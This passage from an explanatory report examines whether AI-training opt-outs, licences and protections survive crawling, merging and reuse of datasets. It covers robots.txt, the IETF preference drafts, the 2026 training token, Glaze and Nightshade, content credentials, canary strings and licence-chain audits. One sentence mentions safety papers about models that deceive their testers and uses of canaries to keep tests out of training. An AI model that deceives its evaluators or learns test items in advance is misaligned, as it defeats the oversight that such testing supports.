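Biddle and colleagues discuss fingerprinting, which may be more useful than locks for licensed datasets. The seller hides a different mark in each customer's copy, so that the seller can trace a stray copy to whoever leaked it. The hospital in the earlier example could have used this to find out which of three research teams had lost a record. However, customers who compare their copies can damage the marks, individual copies cost more to produce, and a match is statistical evidence that the accused can dispute. Tracing a leaked file to its source also doesn't show that someone trained a model on it.

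In the Sony BMG case, copy protection burdened the customers who had paid, and restrictions on training data could likewise burden the developers who comply. Developers who respect opt-outs already train on less data than those who ignore them. If complying also means installing awkward software or losing access to data they are entitled to use, more of them may use unprotected copies instead.

### Protection inside the picture

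Some artists have tried changing the work itself to make it less useful for training, which neither DRM nor sticky policies do. The best-known tools for this are Glaze, released in March 2023, and Nightshade, both from a team at the University of Chicago. They make small changes to an image's pixels, called perturbations, that people barely notice but that affect how a model processes the image.

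Glaze is meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model to imitate a particular artist. In an example on the Glaze website, a realistic charcoal portrait looks unchanged to a person, but a model processes it as abstract art in the style of Jackson Pollock. Someone who then asks the model for a picture in the artist's style gets something quite different. Nightshade is more aggressive and is meant to make a model learn false associations between words and pictures. Its developers argued that AI companies could ignore opt-out lists without consequences. Their aim, as MediaNama (2024) quotes it, was "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" rather than to break models.

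This approach has an advantage over a line in robots.txt because the protection is in the pixels and goes wherever the image goes. Glaze's makers say that it survives screenshots, cropping and compression. The picture would still be protected if a curator discarded every label and web address. Artists clearly wanted protection like this, and by June 2025 the two tools had almost nine million downloads combined.

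Other researchers have since found ways to remove the protection. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) reports a system that recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images in tests, with no false alarms on unprotected ones, and effectively removed the perturbations. It also worked on Glaze. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary image-generation models could defeat six protection schemes, and that more capable models were better at it.

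The difficulty is much the same as with DVDs. An artist has to choose the protection before publishing the picture, but whoever downloads the picture can take as long as they like to remove the protection, using tools developed later. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of such methods, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field should "retire the promise of absolute prevention" and instead judge a protection by the burden it imposes, the uses it lets an owner authorise and the evidence it leaves behind.

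Glaze's makers call it "not a permanent solution" on their website and present it as help for artists until laws and regulations catch up. When an earlier group of researchers published a removal method in 2024, the Glaze team replied that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are also imperfect but still very useful. They said that removal often damaged the picture, particularly faces and textured art, and they released a more resistant version. They added that artists understand they will have to update their tools and process their images again.

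The reply is reasonable for new work. Someone who wants to imitate one living artist may well give up if removing the protection takes effort and spoils some pictures. But the comparison with spam filters fails for pictures that are already online. Updating a spam filter protects email that hasn't arrived yet, but updating Glaze does nothing for copies that scrapers have already saved. Large developers can also spread the cost of building a removal tool over millions of images.

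Because LightShed detects protected pictures accurately, a developer could also use its detector to leave them out of its training data. An artist who uses Nightshade has made their wishes fairly clear. The perturbation would then work as an opt-out signal that stays with every copy, but only for developers who choose to look for it.

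## Can a website's refusal of AI training reach the companies that train?

Most publishers put a refusal in robots.txt, which is free, and rely on AI companies to read it, rather than altering their work to protect it. Whether the refusal reaches the people who train a model depends largely on how those people got the page.

### What robots.txt controls

Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed robots.txt in 1994, when badly behaved crawlers were overloading websites. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in 2022. The site owner puts a plain text file at the top level of the site. A short one might look like this:

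```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /reviews/
Allow: /reviews/archive/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /private/
```

GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, should fetch nothing under these rules. CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, should skip the reviews except for the archived ones, because the longest matching path takes precedence. Every other crawler follows the group with the asterisk and should skip only the private folder. The web server doesn't enforce these rules, so a crawler that never opens the file receives the same pages as one that does.

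Each robots.txt rule applies to a crawler and a path on one host. Specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* notes that even a subdomain of the same site needs its own file. Suppose a newspaper refuses GPTBot, but a partner site reprints one of its articles and a reader pastes the text into a forum. The partner's file governs one copy and the forum's file governs the other, even though the words are identical. The journalist who wrote the article probably can't edit any of the three files, and an illustrator who posts pictures on a social platform probably can't edit the platform's file either.

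An archived copy of a web page does not include the site's robots.txt file. Common Crawl publishes the robots.txt files that its crawler fetched, but in archives separate from the pages. A developer can look up the rules that applied on the day of the crawl only if they still have the page's address and crawl date.

A publisher who wants to refuse AI training can't disallow everything under the asterisk, because that would also turn away search engines. The publisher has to list each AI crawler by name and update the list when a new one appears. In 2023, Google partly separated search from AI training by introducing Google-Extended, a name that no crawler uses. Googlebot still fetches the page for search, and Google checks the Google-Extended rule before it trains its Gemini models on the text.

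Robots.txt already expressed some limits on use, but it was designed for crawling and the fit is still awkward. Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Illyes* on 22 October that a new Google video described the standard as covering crawling, not how anyone uses the content. Eight days later, Google backed a robots.txt rule that is only about use.

### The dispute over "search" and "AI use"

The IETF had been trying to settle this since January 2025, when it chartered a working group called AI Preferences, or AIPREF. One of the group's two documents defines a vocabulary of uses that a publisher can allow or refuse, and the other describes how to attach those preferences to content, for example in robots.txt.

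In June 2025 the working group thought it was nearly finished. In September it issued a last call, the final request for comments before a draft leaves the group, and several participants raised fundamental objections. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) singles out the objection that AI is a technique and not a purpose. By this argument, refusing "AI" is much like refusing the use of the Python programming language. The objection mattered in practice because search engines use AI throughout, so a broad refusal could remove a site from search results against its owner's wishes.

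The draft had also assumed that developers can clearly separate training a model from feeding content to a finished one, as Open Future (2026) explains. At a meeting in Zurich that October, the group tried defining uses by what comes out of the system instead. It proposed three categories:

- foundation model production, which meant training or fine-tuning a large general-purpose model
- AI output, which meant using content to generate what users see
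- search, a restricted form of AI output with a link to the source and only word-for-word excerpts.

The December 2025 draft kept model production and search but dropped the separate category for AI output. According to the minutes of a 2026 working group session, published by the IETF, AI output had "seemed promising in Zurich" but had since attracted criticism, and the editors had removed many of the contentious terms. Some participants feared that sites refusing AI training would lose their place in search results, and saw this as an imbalance of power. The chairs wanted to finish a minimal version.

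By August 2026 the vocabulary had two entries. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines AI model training as using an asset to adjust the weights of a model that generates synthetic content. Fine-tuning a chatbot on an article would count, because it changes the weights. Training a spam filter would not, because it doesn't generate content. Pasting the article into a chatbot's prompt would not count either, because the weights stay the same.

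The search category covers applications whose main purpose is to select items and direct users to them. It requires a link to the original location and excludes summaries. Permission for search includes permission to train models on the content, as long as the models and their output are used only for the search application. A publisher who allows search but refuses training therefore still lets a search company train its ranking system on the site.

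Neither definition had the working group's consensus in that draft. Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, wrote in early November that the group had made progress on training and had mostly agreed on search for now. The group was still arguing about everything else that happens after training, which participants have called "AI use", "inference" or "grounding". Grounding means retrieving content to help a model answer a particular question. For many publishers this is now the more pressing issue, since an AI answer can replace a visit to their site. EDRLab, a digital publishing organisation, asked why the group spent so much time on search and set aside the content that goes into a model's answers, which EDRLab considered more important.

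The vocabulary draft's security section states that "preferences are not a security mechanism", and it leaves the recipient to decide whether to follow them. It also says that a preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from the server. The author may want something different, and so may a site owner whose hosting company chose the default.

The draft does cover pages with several signals. If any of them refuses a use, the combined answer is a refusal. If none covers the use, the answer is "unknown", and the draft doesn't specify what a developer should do then. A private contract would normally override the signal, so a publisher could refuse everyone by default and then sell permission to one company.

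### The October 2026 token

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a much narrower proposal to the IETF, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support for it the same day. It adds no new commands to robots.txt. The site owner writes an ordinary group and puts a reserved name, which Kelley calls a policy token, where the crawler's name would normally go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the example in the draft:

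```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This refuses AI training on the whole site except for the press kit. The token uses the working group's definition of AI training and applies to every crawler, including future ones. Existing software can read the group because the grammar is unchanged. That was the main reason to prefer it to the working group's own draft, which already had a similar mechanism. The internet company Cloudflare had instead introduced a new line, Content-Signal, which site owners add to a normal robots.txt group to say yes or no to search, training and AI input. But Google's software for reading robots.txt drops lines it doesn't recognise.

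Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out that the asterisk group never matches the token, so a site that already disallows every crawler has not stated a training preference in this format. Sasson also notes that a crawler whose operator respects the token can still download the page, but the operator is then supposed to keep the page out of training.

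This makes a violation harder to see. When GPTBot ignores an ordinary Disallow rule, the visit appears in the site's server log. But if a company legitimately downloads a page for search and later trains on it despite the token, the log looks the same as if the company had complied. The site owner has to trust a decision made inside the company, perhaps months after the download.

The four companies have different timetables. Microsoft will honour the token from 1 February 2027, as it crawls pages. Google's crawler documentation gives a date of early 2027, while its announcement, quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026), gives only the year. OpenAI has promised support within months. Kelley told the working group that Anthropic had started implementing the draft, but gave no date for it to take effect. Meta has not committed to it.

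The same token will also have different effects. Google plans to treat it as a refusal of Google-Extended, unless the site sets a separate Google-Extended rule. Google-Extended covers grounding in the Gemini app as well as training, so a publisher who wants to refuse only training may also disappear from Gemini's answers. The site's ordinary Google Search listing won't change.

*Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that a publisher can refuse training and still let Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite its articles. Microsoft will also accept a training preference for a single page, either in a tag on the page or in the header the server sends with it, and this preference overrides robots.txt. OpenAI's existing crawler rules stay in force, but according to Sasson the company hasn't explained which rule applies when GPTBot's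 group and the token conflict.

Under Microsoft's change, a refusal can also lapse without the publisher changing its mind. Sites have been able to use two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, to keep pages out of Microsoft's AI training and grounding, but Microsoft will stop honoring them for that purpose on 1 March 2027. Sasson adds that once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it will disregard the old tags on all the site's other pages. A publisher who tries the new preference on a few pages could therefore remove the protection from the rest of the site.

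Despite the four companies' support, the token isn't a standard. The IETF's page for Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* labels it an individual draft that is "not endorsed by the IETF" and has no formal standing. Anyone can submit such a draft, and according to Cooper, people submit over 1,000 a year. The working group may adopt Kelley's draft, merge it into its own attachment draft, or leave it alone, in which case it will expire in May 2027.

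Cooper thinks this may not matter much, since a token that the largest AI and search companies read could become the standard in practice. But she finds it notable that the token has no counterpart for search. Google and Microsoft together hold nearly the whole search market, and they could have made it easy for websites to allow search but refuse training.

Publishers' representatives raised other objections. In *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' standards coalition, called backing the draft before the IETF had reviewed it "the antithesis" of the standards process. Springer also reads the draft as permitting training unless a publisher refuses. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online publishers, called the token "window dressing" because the companies had not promised to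 avoid buying text from other scrapers or using Common Crawl.

Bannister's objection seems the most serious for restrictions meant to travel with data. A company could obey the token on every page its own crawler visits and still train on somebody else's copy of the same article. To prevent this, the company would have to compare the addresses in every dataset it acquires with publishers' current refusals, as the Apertus developers did with robots.txt. Springer describes the defaults correctly, but treating silence as a refusal would exclude most of the web, including many sites whose owners don't mind.

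### Signals inside the work

An alternative is to put the refusal in the file itself, so that anyone who copies the file also copies the refusal. Cameras and editing programs have long written metadata into image files, such as the photographer's name and a copyright notice. In 2023, the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, added a field where a photographer can prohibit data mining or AI training.

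Content credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The software that creates or edits a picture adds a manifest, a record of who made it, with which tools and with what changes. The software includes a hash of the picture in the manifest and signs the manifest digitally. If someone alters the pixels without updating the manifest, the hash no longer matches the picture. The manifest can also include a statement about AI training, and Adobe offers artists a free tool for adding one.

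The method resembles the HP scheme for patient records, but without the encryption, so a recipient who discards a C2PA manifest still has a usable picture. That picture then looks like the billions that never had one.

Ordinary image processing often removes a refusal embedded in a file's metadata. A screenshot captures only what is on the screen. Many websites resize and compress uploaded images to save space, and write a new file without the old metadata. People who build image datasets often do the same, because models need pictures of a standard size. Any metadata that survives is lost when the training program converts the file into a grid of pixel values, which is all the model receives. A developer who wants to respect such a refusal must therefore read it soon after downloading the file and store it in a separate column of the dataset.

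Evidence from social platforms is discouraging. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials to eight platforms, and only one told users that the video wasn't real. The Post was testing labels for viewers, not training opt-outs, and a platform could in principle keep the credentials without displaying them. But the main purpose of content credentials is to show people that a video is fake, and the platforms mostly failed to do that, so they are unlikely to handle a less prominent field about AI training any better.

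C2PA's designers anticipated that images could lose their manifests. Software can add an invisible watermark to the picture, or compute a fingerprint from its appearance, and use either to find the lost manifest in an online database. This might reconnect a screenshot with the original image's refusal of AI training. But the developer would have to be willing to look up every image.

Plain text has no good place for metadata, so researchers use canary strings. The string is usually long and random, so that it practically never occurs by chance. It stands next to a sentence asking developers not to train on the document. Any developer can find the string with a text search, without knowing where the document came from. BIG-bench, a large 2022 collection of test questions for language models, has one in its files, and Anthropic now adds them to its published transcripts. Some AI safety researchers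 add canaries to papers about how models might deceive their testers, so that models don't learn the tests in advance.

A canary survives copying as long as the copier takes the whole document. It is easy to lose by accident in several ordinary steps:

- Extraction software may discard the canary with the header or footer, or skip it if it is in a hidden comment.
- Someone who converts a benchmark into a table of questions and answers may leave out the warning at the top of the file.
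- A program that splits long documents into passages leaves the string in only one of them.
- A blog post that quotes three test questions normally doesn't quote the canary.

Translating or paraphrasing the questions separates them from the canary too. So developers should search for canaries as early as possible and drop the entire document when they find one. This also removes harmless pages that mention the string only to explain the convention, but losing them matters little.

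BIG-bench's canary string did not keep the benchmark out of GPT-4's training data. OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered the training set, and it left the benchmark out of its reported results. Either the filtering missed the string or the copies that got in no longer contained it. Users have since found that some models can recite the canary, which is evidence that they were trained on text containing it, although that text may have been a page about the canary rather than the benchmark.

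This failure happened even though OpenAI had good reason to exclude the test questions. A news publisher's canary would depend on a developer making an effort to remove data it would rather keep.

### How many sites refuse, and do crawlers comply?

The best historical account is *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group. They examined 14,000 web domains behind three widely used text datasets, including C4, which Google researchers built from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Between 2023 and 2024, new robots.txt rules fully restricted about 5% of the text in C4 and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. The sites' terms of service restricted about 45% of C4, but these are written for people, and crawlers mostly don't read them.

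The gap between 5% and 28% exists because large news sites and forums have lawyers and content to sell, while most small sites never edit the file. More recent surveys found the same split. BuzzStream, a marketing software company, checked 100 leading British and American news sites around the end of 2025 and found that 79% blocked at least one AI training crawler. Lawenda's 2026 survey of ordinary websites found opt-outs on fewer than 4% even in the Czech Republic. Refusal is therefore close to the norm for a developer who wants high-quality recent journalism, but still rare for one who mainly wants a large quantity of text.

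Whether crawlers obey is harder to measure, because some don't identify themselves. Kim, Bock and colleagues (*Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, 2025) changed the robots.txt files on their university's websites and used the server logs to follow 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. The bots complied less often as the rules became stricter. Some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

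TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem. Its figure also counts both training crawlers and bots that fetch a page because a user has asked about it, and some companies argue that robots.txt shouldn't apply to those user requests. The increase probably reflects the growth of AI search at least as much as worse behaviour by training crawlers.

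ScalePost, another company that tracks AI traffic for publishers, monitored more than 50 publisher properties for 30 days in autumn 2026. Abu-Fadel reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made roughly a billion requests, of which only 0.15% were for robots.txt. A crawler can save a copy of the file instead of reading it again before every page, so this low share doesn't mean the crawlers rarely checked it. The formal standard advises against relying on a saved copy for more than about a day. The 0.15% comes to 1.5 million requests, or up to 1,000 per property per day. If they were spread at all evenly, the crawlers were checking often enough to follow that advice. The figure doesn't show whether they then obeyed the file.

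None of these studies measures whether a refusal keeps text out of a model. Even if a newspaper's server log shows that GPTBot stayed away, OpenAI may have obtained the same articles from Common Crawl, a data broker or a site that had copied them. Logs are even less informative for sites that use the new token, because it permits the visit and forbids only the later use.

### The case for signals that nobody enforces

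Supporters of voluntary signals can reasonably answer that the alternatives are worse or much more expensive. Adding three lines to a text file takes a minute and works equally well for a national newspaper and a hobbyist. Unlike the copy protection on Sony BMG's discs, those lines don't make anything slower or harder for people to use. A handful of companies train most of the leading models, so a signal that four of them honour covers a lot of training. The signal also makes it hard for those companies to claim that they didn't know a publisher's wishes, and in the European Union a machine-readable refusal also has legal weight.

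Even Bannister conceded that the token was worth having, as "one other arrow" among the thousand or so things that publishers have to do. A site or its hosting company can also block crawlers at the network level by refusing to send them the page. This works on crawlers that ignore robots.txt, as long as the site can recognise them. But blocking also protects only that site's copy, and a scraper that imitates an ordinary browser may get through.

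The critics are right that a signal can't stop a company that decides to ignore it. But earlier copies may be the bigger problem in practice, because they make the signal ineffective even when everyone acts in good faith. A token added in 2027 won't change the copies that Common Crawl and dataset builders already hold. Microsoft's promise to apply preferences as it crawls suggests that a refusal will take effect at the next visit, but leaves open what happens to text collected on earlier visits.

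Crawler operators could fix part of this with little extra work. When a crawler downloads a page, it has usually read the site's robots.txt already, so its operator could store the site's preference in the same record as the text, address and date. The refusal would then be in the dataset as well as on the publisher's server, though everyone who handles the dataset afterwards would still have to keep it there.

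## What happens to restrictions as datasets are copied, merged and reused?

When a crawler operator stores a refusal alongside a page, the refusal is just another column in a table, and the next person to handle the table may not need that column.

### How one article loses its refusal

Suppose a regional newspaper publishes an article about ferry delays and doesn't want anyone to train AI on it. The newspaper adds the new token to its robots.txt file, puts a tag with the same meaning in the page's HTML header, and writes "No AI training" in the footer. A tourist board reprints the article on its website, with permission but without any of these marks. Both copies then enter the pipeline.

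| Step | What the dataset contains afterwards | What is left of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | The whole page, its address and the date | The tag and the footer; the robots.txt file is in a separate archive |
| Text extraction | The article, the address and the date | Only the address, which leads back to the newspaper's robots.txt |
| Duplicate removal | One of the two copies | The address, if the newspaper's copy stays; nothing, if the reprint stays |
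| Merging | The text and the name of an earlier collection | Nothing, unless someone still has that collection |
| Re-upload | The text, with one licence label for the whole dataset | Nothing, and the new label may permit any use |
| Tokenisation | A sequence of numbers | Nothing |

After text extraction, a developer can still recover the refusal by checking the page's address against a list of sites that have opted out, as the Apertus team did. Duplicate removal can defeat this check. Extraction has stripped the footers and menus in which the two pages differed, so the software finds two nearly identical texts. If the crawler visited the newspaper in March and the tourist board in May, a rule like Olmo's, which keeps the latest copy, will keep the reprint. A developer who checks its address will find only the tourist board's site, which never opted out.

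This is worse than having no address, which would at least show that something was unknown. Removing all the newspaper's pages before looking for duplicates doesn't help either, because the reprint stays in.

A curator could instead save the addresses of all the copies and drop the text if any of those sites refused AI training. The list would usually be short, since CuraWeb found four or five copies of each text on average. But if a website copied Wikipedia articles and refused AI training, this rule would also drop Wikipedia's text. So the curator would have to decide whose refusal counts, and the earliest crawl date is only weak evidence of who published something first.

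The later losses don't require much carelessness. A curator who combines twenty collections may keep only the columns that all twenty share. Someone else then uploads only the news articles to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing datasets and models, and chooses a licence label, which can be badly wrong. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, give the example of Books3, which circulated under the MIT licence. That licence permits almost any use, but the dataset's 196,640 books came from a pirate library.

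*OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) points out that common tokenising programs discard whatever metadata is left. A developer may also ask a language model to rewrite the article as questions and answers before training on it. A search for the original wording would then probably miss the rewritten version. If that model's developer hasn't disclosed its training data, the rewriting adds what Hohensinner and colleagues describe as a second layer of unknown sources.

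### What audits of licences have found

Researchers have also measured the loss of licences on whole datasets, a closely related problem. In the best-known early audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), legal and machine learning experts traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular fine-tuning collections. More than 70% of the licences on hosting sites were unspecified. Of the Hugging Face labels the team checked, 66% put the dataset in a different category of permitted use from its author's licence, often a more permissive one.

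The team searched papers, code repositories and project pages for the missing terms, and reduced the share of unspecified licences from 72% to 30%. More than half of the missing licences therefore existed elsewhere but had not stayed with the data.

A group at Queen's University in Canada has since followed licences further, from a dataset to the models trained on it and then to applications that use those models. The group gets the names of each model's training datasets from its Hugging Face page. It then searches GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for programs that use the model, and checks that the code loads the model and doesn't just mention it in a comment.

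Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, studied the MIT, Apache and BSD licences, whose terms should be the easiest to follow. These licences allow nearly any use, as long as people who redistribute the work include the licence text and the copyright notice. Of 1,015 datasets labelled with one of these licences, only 36 included the full licence text, and only 23 included both the text and a copyright notice.

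The team then took datasets and models that had both and searched the files of everything built on them for the same notice, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The model kept the dataset's notice in only 16 of 58 dataset-to-model links. Of 2,227 applications, 142 kept at least one notice from a dataset or model they depended on.

The first of these samples is small, and the search would miss a developer who credited the dataset in different words. Still, the test included only cases where the publisher had supplied the notice, so developers only had to copy a file to keep it. Most application developers evidently knew how licences work, since 74% of the permissively licensed applications had their own licence text and notice in order. The audit suggests that the websites' conventions explain much of the difference. GitHub users expect a separate licence file, while on Hugging Face the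 licence is usually an entry in the description of the dataset or model.

*Don't Trust the Label* examines more restrictive terms in 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the dataset, model or application had no declared licence, which by default means the owner reserves all rights. Yet when the dataset had no declared licence, the model had a definite one 88.8% of the time. A few old and popular datasets account for most of these cases. ImageNet-1K, a standard image collection with no declared licence, leads to 243 models and 1,709 applications.

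Where the dataset, model and application all had a licence, permissive terms lasted to the end of the chain in 95.1% of cases, compared with below 7% for every category with stronger conditions. One dataset, wukong100m, forbids commercial use, but none of its 89 downstream models has that restriction. The licence for StarCoder, a code-writing model, bans certain harmful uses. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) explains that anyone who shares the model or a modified version must pass on the same restrictions or similar ones. Of 321 applications that use StarCoder and declare a licence, 314 don't have that type of licence.

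The 95.1% is less impressive given that 91.1% of the application licences in such chains were permissive anyway, according to an earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025). Programmers who always choose MIT without looking at the model's terms will "preserve" every permissive licence and lose all the others. The results fit this habit at least as well as they fit a deliberate effort to remove restrictions.

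The audits also don't show how many licences were broken. An application's licence normally covers its own code, and a program that downloads StarCoder when it starts may not be sharing the model. Either way, someone who reads only the application's licence won't learn about StarCoder's restrictions. The audits cover only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and nobody knows whether developers of the other models are more or less careful.

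The same drift appears when developers build one model from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to change from commercial or restrictive terms to permissive or copyleft ones (copyleft requires derived works to keep the same terms).

Even perfect copying of these labels wouldn't protect the ferry article, because a single licence for a whole dataset can't record a refusal that covers one document among billions.

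### How restrictions combine

Better record-keeping raises a further problem, because a curator who knows every source's terms still has to decide which terms apply to the mixture. The cautious answer is that a merged dataset inherits every prohibition from every input. If P(D) is the set of prohibitions on a dataset D, the propagation rule is

P(D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ) = P(D₁) ∪ P(D₂) ∪ … ∪ P(Dₙ).

Suppose a curator merges news articles marked "no AI training" with medical texts marked "no commercial use" and some unrestricted Wikipedia pages. If a use is allowed only when all the inputs allow it, nobody may train on the merged dataset or use it commercially. Under this rule, adding data can introduce prohibitions but never remove them. CamFlow's secrecy tags accumulate in the same way.

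Merged datasets also accumulate duties, some of which contradict each other. One share-alike licence may require derived works to permit commercial use while another requires them to forbid it, so no licence for the merged work can satisfy both. LicenseRec, a program from the 2025 audit, checks for this by listing the output licences each input allows and keeping those that appear on every list. In 78.0% of the conflicts it detected between datasets and models, at least one licence would have worked. In 14.2%, changing the model's licence could not resolve the conflict.

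The union rule also restricts large mixtures very quickly. If a dataset has 50 sources, and each has an independent 5% chance of having some prohibition, the probability that the whole is free of any is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077,

or about 7.7%. In the other 92.3% of cases, the whole dataset inherits at least one restriction, although on average only two or three of the 50 sources have any.

Web data has far more sources. Even at the 0.70% opt-out rate that Lawenda found in Germany, a collection from 100 sites has about an even chance of including at least one that has opted out. With 1,000 sites, the chance is above 99.9%. These figures assume that sites opt out independently, but one hosting company's default can opt out thousands of sites at once. This makes collections with no opt-outs somewhat more likely, but makes little difference for a crawl of the whole web.

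A curator who follows the rule must therefore either restrict everything or filter individual records. Restricting everything makes most large datasets useless for training because of a small part of their contents. Filtering keeps the other 47 or 48 sources, but it only works if every record still has its own terms after the merge. It also lets different users take different parts. A university could keep the non-commercial medical texts that a company has to leave out. (The audits suggest that many people instead choose a permissive label for the whole mixture and move on.)

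Mahari and colleagues' tools do part of this. If a dataset has several licences, the team records the strictest condition of each kind, and developers can then filter a collection by those conditions. But the filter keeps or drops whole datasets, so it would work for the medical texts but not for one article inside a web crawl.

Filtering out 5% of the sources can reduce a dataset's value by more than 5%, because leading news sites are among the most likely to refuse. Mahari and colleagues also found that datasets closed to commercial use were richer in creative tasks, newer material and languages with little available text.

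Some products of a dataset should not inherit all its restrictions. If a researcher counts how often each word occurs in the newspaper's archive, it seems excessive to forbid AI training on the table of counts, but a translation of the ferry article should clearly keep the refusal. The rule for passing on restrictions therefore has to depend on the processing step as well as the inputs.

Zhao and colleagues list this as one of five requirements for policies that could last through the whole life of a dataset or model. The other four are:

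1. The people concerned can state each policy precisely and unambiguously themselves.
2. Others can extend the policy language with new concepts.
3. A policy admits future users by default, provided that they meet its conditions.
4. Software can check policies from several inputs at once.

Admitting future users by default is sensible for public data, since a newspaper can't list everyone who might use its archive. Deriving policies for new products is the hardest requirement, because somebody has to decide in advance how each kind of pipeline step affects each kind of restriction. For training, people still disagree about whether the weights inherit any restrictions.

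### Can software work out the combined terms?

Some of the same researchers have built MG Analyzer, a program that tries to do this for existing licences (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!*). It takes a list of the steps someone used to make a dataset or model and works out what each product contains, such as the three datasets inside a merged one. It then applies the rules for each licence, which the team translated by hand from the legal text. For example, combining code under the GPL, a copyleft software licence, with other code produces a derivative, and anyone who publishes the derivative must use a compatible licence. Finally, the program compares the rights the user needs with those the licences grant, and reports any problems.

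In one of the paper's examples, a user translates a collection of arXiv papers with a model, merges the result with a collection of legal texts and publishes the combined dataset. The arXiv papers' licence forbids commercial use. MG Analyzer tracks that condition through the translation and the merge, then reports an error at publication, where the user needs commercial rights.

The program also reveals gaps in the licences. Duan and colleagues combined two models whose Creative Commons licences forbid commercial use. The program reported errors for selling access to the combined model, but not for selling text the model had generated, because those licences have no rules about a model's output. A restriction can therefore stop applying even when everyone records every step correctly. Duan and colleagues worked with a law firm on new model licences, and the non-commercial one covers generated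 text, but it only helps with models whose developers adopt it.

A more basic objection is that licence terms are too ambiguous to encode. It is unclear whether "non-commercial" covers a free product from a large company, or whether averaging the weights of two models triggers the GPL's clause on "aggregates", which was written for software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* cites interviews in which even legal experts described a grey area, so a program's firm answer may only be somebody's guess.

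The audit's own numbers seem to support this objection. Its rules flagged conflicts in 35.5% of the links between models and applications. The European Commission's compatibility table flagged 3.2% of the same links, and a table from an earlier study flagged 1.1%.

However, most of the difference from the Commission's table probably arises because the table was made for conventional software and doesn't cover the special terms of AI licences. About 85% of the conflicts in the audit involve a model with an AI licence and an application with a permissive one. Without those, the audit's rate falls to about 5%, much closer to 3.2%, so the rules differ less on ordinary licences than the headline figures suggest.

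Defenders reply that partial encoding still catches the clear cases. If someone copies a non-commercial dataset into a new one and labels the result MIT, a program can detect the mismatch without settling what "non-commercial" means in borderline cases. For doubtful cases, MG Analyzer applies licence terms broadly by design, for instance by extending the GPL's rules on source code to model weights. This produces more false alarms, which a lawyer can review.

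The reply is convincing if people use such programs to find problems, but much less convincing if they treat a report that lists no conflicts as permission. There are many problems to find. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) compared encoded licence terms along similar supply chains and found conflicts in 52% of cases. But these programs depend on an accurate list of steps and sources. "No AI training" is one of the easier restrictions to encode, yet a program would still miss the ferry article, because by the time a developer runs it, nothing in the dataset connects the article to the newspaper.

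### Keeping a record for every document

OriginBlame is a program for keeping that connection. Xue designed it for contributors who want to withdraw their work from a training set, but a curator could also use its records to act on a publisher's refusal.

The program keeps three linked tables. One lists authors, another lists source files with their licences and authors, and the third lists every record in the finished dataset with its sources. The program identifies each record by a hash of its content. The curator registers the authors and sources and adds one command to the pipeline, just before it writes each record. When an author withdraws, the curator marks that author once, and the program can follow the links to every affected record.

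Tokenisation packs many documents into one long sequence of numbers, so OriginBlame keeps an extra table that lists, in order, how many tokens each document produced. If the first two documents have 500 and 300 tokens and the ferry article comes next with 400, the article occupies tokens 801 to 1,200. OriginBlame can therefore find a document's tokens without labelling each one.

Xue tested the system on 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia with about 480,000 contributors. In a sample of 10,000 records, one contributor had worked on 99. A curator who knew only that this person's work was somewhere in the sample would have had to delete all 10,000 records to remove it. Precise tracking made little difference for a bot that had edited 7,953 of the records. The system also can't separate the writing of people who worked on the same page, so removing one contributor's records removes other people's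 writing too.

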